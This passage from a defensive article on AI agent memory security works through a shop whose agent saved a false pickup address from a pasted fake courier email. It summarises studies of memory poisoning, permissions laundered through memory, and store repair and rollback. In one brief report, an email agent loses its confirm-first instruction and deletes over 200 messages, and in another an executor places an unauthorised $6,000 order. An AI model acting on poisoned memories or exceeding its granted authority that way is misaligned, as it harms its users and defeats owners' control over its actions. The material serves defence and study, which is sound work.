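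The objection is correct, but origin still matters because different people have authority over different questions. Ana decides where she wants her parcels, and the courier decides which depots are open. A provenance record lets the shop check whether an answer came from the right person. For sensitive values, Zep advises operators to consult an authenticated system of record instead of copying the value from memory. The agent could suggest Mill Street from memory, while the booking program reads the address from Ana's account and checks it against the courier's current list. If Mill Street closed yesterday, the signature on Ana's record will still be valid, but the courier's list will show the closure.

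## Limiting the damage of a bad memory and repairing the store

No filter, approval step or signature keeps out every false memory, so operators also have to plan for the ones that get in. They can limit what the agent may do based on a memory, and repair the store once somebody notices the problem.

### Memory as evidence

Zep tells customers to treat memory as "evidence for a decision" and never as an instruction, a credential or a permission. Suppose the shop's store contains this line:

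> Ana's refunds now go to the account ending 4471.

The agent may use the line as a reason to ask Ana whether she has changed banks, but it must not send money to that account just because the account appears in a memory.

This rule affects where a program puts memories in the prompt. Models generally give the system prompt more weight than a user's message, so a memory placed there also gets more weight, whoever wrote it. According to Zep, OpenAI tells developers to keep untrusted text out of these privileged messages. Anthropic recommends returning such text as the result of a real tool call, because Claude treats tool results with the most scepticism. A tool call takes an extra exchange with the model, which can be too slow for a voice agent. In that case, Zep suggests putting the memories in a user message and labelling them as data, but warns that the model may still follow an instruction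 in the labelled text.

Claude Managed Agents mostly fits this advice, because the contents of memory files reach the model as tool results. But Anthropic says the platform also adds each store's name and description to the system prompt, so the shop shouldn't let any program copy customers' text into a store's description.

Careful placement makes a bad memory less persuasive, but only code outside the model can reliably block an action. The shop's refund tool might work like this:

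```
def refund(session, order_id):
    order = orders.get(order_id)
    if order.customer_id != session.user_id:
        return refuse("not this customer's order")
    if not order.refund_approved:
        return refuse("no approved refund")
    account = customers.get(session.user_id).refund_account
    return pay(account, order.refund_amount)
```

The model supplies only an order number. The program takes Ana's identity from her login and the account from her customer record, which lists a card ending 0093. The money goes to that card even if the model treats the memory about 4471 as true. Zep recommends this kind of check for any action that sends data, changes permissions, deletes something, runs code or moves money.

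If Ana really has changed banks and told only the agent, her refund goes to the old card. The agent can avoid this by sending her to log in and update her account. A harder problem is that the check works only for facts the shop keeps elsewhere. A memory that Ana's last parcel arrived broken may have no matching record, so an employee or a separate system should set `refund_approved`, and the agent should not be able to change it.

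### When memory creates a permission

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent takes its authority from memory. They built 350 pairs of conversations from airline, retail and telecoms tasks. Both conversations in a pair contain the same claim and lead to the same later task. In one, the user makes the claim, so the agent should act on it. In the other, the claim comes from a source that can't authorise the action, such as an outside report or the assistant's own suggestion. At the shop, for example, the new refund account might come from Ana in one conversation and from a stranger's email in the other.

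The team then gave seven models a memory of the claim in several forms:

| What the model received | Prohibited actions taken | Permitted actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| The claim without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The same, with a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
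| The source in words and the label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

In the first row the two rates are almost equal, so the models did not distinguish permitted actions from prohibited ones. The general warning cut both rates by about half, so the models acted less often but no more selectively. The labels made them more selective, although GPT-5.4 mini still took 33.1% of the prohibited actions when it had a label but no description of the source.

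The 50.3% figure assumes that the memory is already in the store. In a full test, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories as well as acting on them, and it took the prohibited action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%). In most of the others, it had left the claim out of memory. When another model traced each memory to a message and the program attached a label, the prohibited actions fell to zero and permitted ones stayed at about 40%. However, the labels depend on who sent the message, so the email that Ana pastes into her chat would probably still get through.

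False permission can also arise without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) mentions an email agent that, when it condensed its context, lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting. It then deleted more than 200 messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

The benchmark EAL-Bench uses two models. The writer model reads an organisation's history and maintains a memory of who may do what. The executor model then receives requests and sees only that memory. A hidden ledger holds the true permissions. In one case, a manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a supplier, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, a purchasing record lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The writer copies this category into the permission, and the executor places a $6,000 order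 for refreshments that nobody authorised.

For unauthorised requests, the chance of harm by this route is

P(false permission in memory) × P(action | false permission in memory)

The first factor reached 45.4% when writers updated a structured memory after each new batch of events, and the second was 99.0%. The executors were obeying the permissions they could see. When the team replaced the faulty memories with correct ones and repeated the requests, the executors took the unauthorised action once in 390 trials.

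Averaged over purchasing, cybersecurity and finance, the rate of unauthorised actions fell from 27.7% when the writer updated its memory bit by bit to 0.8% when it read the whole history at once. As a compromise, the writer rebuilt its memory from the full history after every three batches, which gave a rate of 4.3% but used up to three times as much input. The timing of the rebuild mattered a great deal. In one purchasing test, the rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

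A filter that kept only permissions with valid sources cut unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but it also cut legitimate actions from 93.1% to 53.2%. An instruction to record only what an authorised person had granted helped in purchasing and finance. In cybersecurity, it raised unauthorised actions from 10.5% to 20.4% because the writers produced more malformed updates and old permissions stayed in force.

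Cerruti and colleagues conclude that a safeguard has to act on the memory itself, since changing the executor made almost no difference. But their hidden ledger suggests that an operator with its own ledger could more simply consult it whenever the agent acts. The shop does this with `refund_approved`. An organisation whose permissions exist only in emails and meetings would first have to record them somewhere more reliable.

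### Stopping the spread and finding the source

Suppose that on 20 June Ana complains that a parcel went to Dock Road. The shop keeps its memories about her in a file on Claude Managed Agents, and the file lists Dock Road as her pickup point.

Before repairing anything, the shop should stop its agents from using the file. It can't detach a store from a running session, so it has to end the sessions that use this one. Giving new sessions read-only access would prevent further writes, but the agents would still read the false address. It is probably better to run new sessions without the store for an hour or two, as the shop would in an outage. Archiving the store blocks writes and keeps it out of new sessions, but Anthropic offers no way to reverse this, so it suits a store that the shop means to replace.

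Zep allows a gentler form of quarantine, in which the operator changes the metadata on the suspect source text and sets a filter or access policy that excludes the text from retrieval. Investigators can still read it, and the operator can readmit it if the suspicion proves wrong.

On Managed Agents the shop next looks at the version history, whose entries nobody can edit and which names the session behind each change. For Ana's file, the history might look like this:

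| Version | Date | Change | Made during |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March | Pickup point is Mill Street | Chat with Ana |
| 2 | 3 June | Pickup point is Station Road | Chat with Ana |
| 3 | 10 June | Pickup point is Dock Road | Chat in which Ana pasted an email |
| 4 | 14 June | New phone number | Chat with Ana |

The shop traces version 3 to a session, whose event log lists each file the agent read or wrote. The shop finds the fake courier's email in that log. It can then check what else that session changed and whether the same email reached other customers' chats. The equivalent in Zep is to trace a fact to its source text and then list everything else derived from that text.

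The shop should export this history before going further, because of the 30-day limit on old versions. The limit doesn't apply to a file's recent versions, which Anthropic keeps for as long as the file exists. Ana's file rarely changes, so the March version may well survive. But if someone had deleted the file in April, its history could have disappeared before she complained.

### Restoring one file

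Managed Agents has no restore command. To restore an earlier version, a program has to fetch it and write its text back, which creates a new version. If the shop restored version 2, Ana's pickup point would return to Station Road, but she would lose the phone number she added on 14 June. It makes more sense to start from version 4 and correct only the pickup point.

```
current = read("ana.md")
fixed = replace(current.text, "Dock Road", "Station Road")
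update("ana.md", fixed, only_if_hash=current.hash)
```

The last argument is Anthropic's hash check against accidental overwrites. A session that the shop forgot to end might save a genuine memory to Ana's file between the first line and the third, and without the check the repair would erase it.

If the bad version contains something private, such as a stranger's bank details, the shop can redact that version, which removes the text but keeps the record of who changed the file and when. The platform doesn't allow redaction of the current version of a file, so the shop has to correct the file first.

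In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents make such repairs themselves. They ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of two agents, four memory systems and three models. In one example, an attacker plants payment instructions, valid until 30 June, in a supplier's PDF. The agent saves the account but not the end date, and in July it pays an invoice to the obsolete account.

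The harmful memory persisted in 84.2% of all cases, and the whole attack succeeded in 50.3%. (Zhan and colleagues' identical figure is a coincidence, since they supplied the memory and measured only the action.) The team then asked each poisoned agent to clean up its memory, without saying which entry was bad:

| Result among poisoned cases | Rate |
|---|---|
| Harmful memory removed or corrected | 86.3% |
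| All the required good memories kept | 62.5% |
| Both | 56.1% |

In about 30% of poisoned cases, the agent dealt with the harmful memory but damaged good ones. An operator that checked only whether the harmful memory was gone would have counted those repairs as successful.

The results varied widely between combinations. With GPT-5.5 and a memory system called A-MEM, OpenClaw made a clean repair in 93.3% of poisoned cases and Hermes in 24.0%. The memory software alone is therefore a poor guide to how easily an operator can recover. The team ran each case only once per combination, so small differences are unreliable, but this one is too large to dismiss. The shop's edit to version 4 should be more reliable than any of these repairs, because the shop already knows which line is wrong.

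### Removing what grew from the bad memory

Correcting Ana's file may leave in place other memories that depend on the false one. Between 10 and 20 June, an overnight job might have read the file and written a shared note that customers who work on weekdays prefer Dock Road. The note wouldn't mention Ana or the email, so a text search for either would miss it.

Lin and colleagues describe a study in which agents learned new skills from earlier ones. Removing the harmful source skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

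Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured how far such descendants can spread. Their system, LinEra, is designed to erase private information, but the same links show where a false claim could have gone. LinEra treats everything in the model's prompt as a parent of the memory that the model writes. It then encrypts the new memory d with a key computed from its parents' keys:

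k_d = HKDF(k₁ ‖ … ‖ k_m ‖ s_d)

Here k₁ to k_m are the parents' keys, s_d is the memory's own secret value, and HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys. If the operator destroys the key for the courier's email, nobody can compute the key for any memory that descends from that email. Every copy of those memories becomes unreadable, including copies in backups, without the program having to find them.

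Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations, had a model write memories from the conversations, and then asked the system to forget the secrets. An attacker with every file and all the current keys recovered 70 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each memory had its own independent key, and none with LinEra. The team also found that deleting a memory in version 2.2.1 of Mem0's open-source software writes the old text into a history table, so even a successful deletion can leave a copy.

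The price is that LinEra also erases memories that the forgotten message never influenced, because the model merely had that message in its prompt. If a memory depends on f source messages, and a random share p of all messages has to go, the memory survives with probability

(1 − p)^f

When the model wrote memories from windows of four messages, each memory had 3.8 sources on average. Forgetting 1% of messages should then erase 1 − 0.99^3.8, or about 3.7% of memories, and the measured figure was 3.8%. When the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, each memory had 181.5 sources on average. Forgetting 1% of messages then erased 73.0% of memories. (The formula gives 84% for a memory with the average number of sources, and 77.2% once the team allows for the spread around that average.)

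Lin and colleagues report that, with session summaries, the larger loss cut the agent's accuracy from 27.8 to 13.8 on a scale from 0 to 100. With four-message windows, accuracy fell only from 31.8 to 30.7. Rewriting the lost memories from the surviving messages brought accuracy with session summaries back to 27.9 and took one model call for each affected session.

An operator that runs its own extraction therefore has a good reason to write memories from short stretches of conversation. In this experiment, short stretches gave better answers even before anything went wrong, and they made a later clean-up far smaller. An operator that uses a hosted service may not be able to choose the length.

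The shop shouldn't begin with LinEra's kind of erasure, because if the investigators blamed the wrong email, they couldn't get the erased memories back. It could instead exclude the suspect memories from retrieval, rebuild them from clean sources and wait to destroy the originals in case the investigators made a mistake.

### Rolling back the whole store

An operator who can't tell which memories are bad may prefer to return the whole store to an earlier date. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot of the entire memory after every write. A user can ask in ordinary words to go back to a particular point, such as before the agent learned about Dock Road, and the system searches short descriptions of the changes to find the right snapshot.

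ChronoMem often picks the wrong snapshot to restore. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, the right snapshot ranked first in 20.5% of cases and among the top five in 38.9%. On another benchmark it ranked first in 33.4% of cases according to the paper's results table, or 39.4% according to its text. ChronoMem also discards all the snapshots after the one it restores, so a wrong choice could destroy good memories and leave no later snapshot to return to. An operator should show the user the chosen snapshot before restoring it, or select the snapshot by its identifier, which ChronoMem also allows.

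Restoring a snapshot still works much better than telling the model to disregard what it has learned since. With Llama 3.1 8B, answers about the earlier state scored 36.1 out of 100 after a rollback, 28.9 with a search of the unrestored memory, and 2.3 with an instruction alone. The rollback score is low partly because it includes the cases where ChronoMem restored the wrong snapshot.

An old snapshot may also contain things that the shop has since promised to delete. Suppose Ben asks the shop on 12 June to erase his data, and on 20 June the shop restores a snapshot from 9 June. Ben's memories come back. Lin and colleagues rule this out in a condition they call Rollbackability:

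RB(M_t): for every t₀ ∈ T_t, L(rollback(M_t, t₀)) = P_t(L(M_t₀))

- M_t is the memory now, and M_t₀ is the memory at the earlier time t₀.
- T_t is the set of earlier points that the operator has kept and may restore. It can't be empty.
- L selects the live memory that agents can use, including the search indexes that serve it.
- P_t applies the deletions and access rules in force today.

The restored memory must therefore match what remains of the old one once the operator applies today's rules to it. Ben's data stays out, and so does an April note that he may manage Ana's deliveries, because that permission ended in May. The condition doesn't require rewinding the audit history, so the shop keeps its record of what happened between 9 and 20 June.

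To meet the condition, the shop can keep a list of erased records and withdrawn permissions outside the store, and apply the list to a snapshot before any agent reads it. The list should contain identifiers but no deleted text, and it also has to cover summaries that mention Ben. LinEra would handle these automatically, because the copies in the old snapshot can't be read without a key that no longer exists.

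Managed Agents makes this mistake easy because it keeps the versions of a deleted file for a time. A script that rewrote every file as it stood on 9 June would also recreate Ben's. If the shop had redacted those versions when Ben made his request, the script would have no text to restore.

### Testing the repair

The shop should test the repaired store in a new session. An old session may still have Dock Road in its context, a summary or an unfinished plan, and could save it again. The courier's email can cause the same problem if it remains in an inbox that an agent reads.

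Lin and colleagues recommend testing with direct questions, paraphrases, questions on related subjects and longer conversations. For Ana, the tester could ask where her next order will go, then which pickup points are convenient for her. The tester should also check that the store itself still contains Ana's phone number and her note about weekdays. Zep also advises checking that the application blocks a sensitive action supported only by memory. The shop can put the false refund account in a test store and check that the money would still go to the card ending 0093.

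One successful test may not show that a repair will last. Lin and colleagues describe a repair method that traces which actions depended on a faulty memory and redoes only those steps. It improved immediate recovery, but some faults came back. They propose following a repaired system through its later updates, which seems sensible because two ordinary updates in EAL-Bench undid the benefit of a rebuild.

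Repairing the store will not undo actions the agents have already taken, such as sending a parcel, a payment or an email. ChronoMem explicitly excludes such effects from its scope. The shop needs a separate log of each action its agents take, with the identifiers of the memories they used. Zep advises leaving the memories' contents out of such logs, since the log would otherwise become another copy to protect and erase.

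The shop can use that log to list every parcel, refund and message since 10 June that depended on the false address or its descendants. It can ask the courier to redirect parcels still on the way, ask the bank to recall a payment, and tell Ana what happened. Some of these attempts will fail, so delaying actions that are hard to reverse is worthwhile. If the shop held large refunds for a day, it could cancel one when a customer reported a problem within that time.
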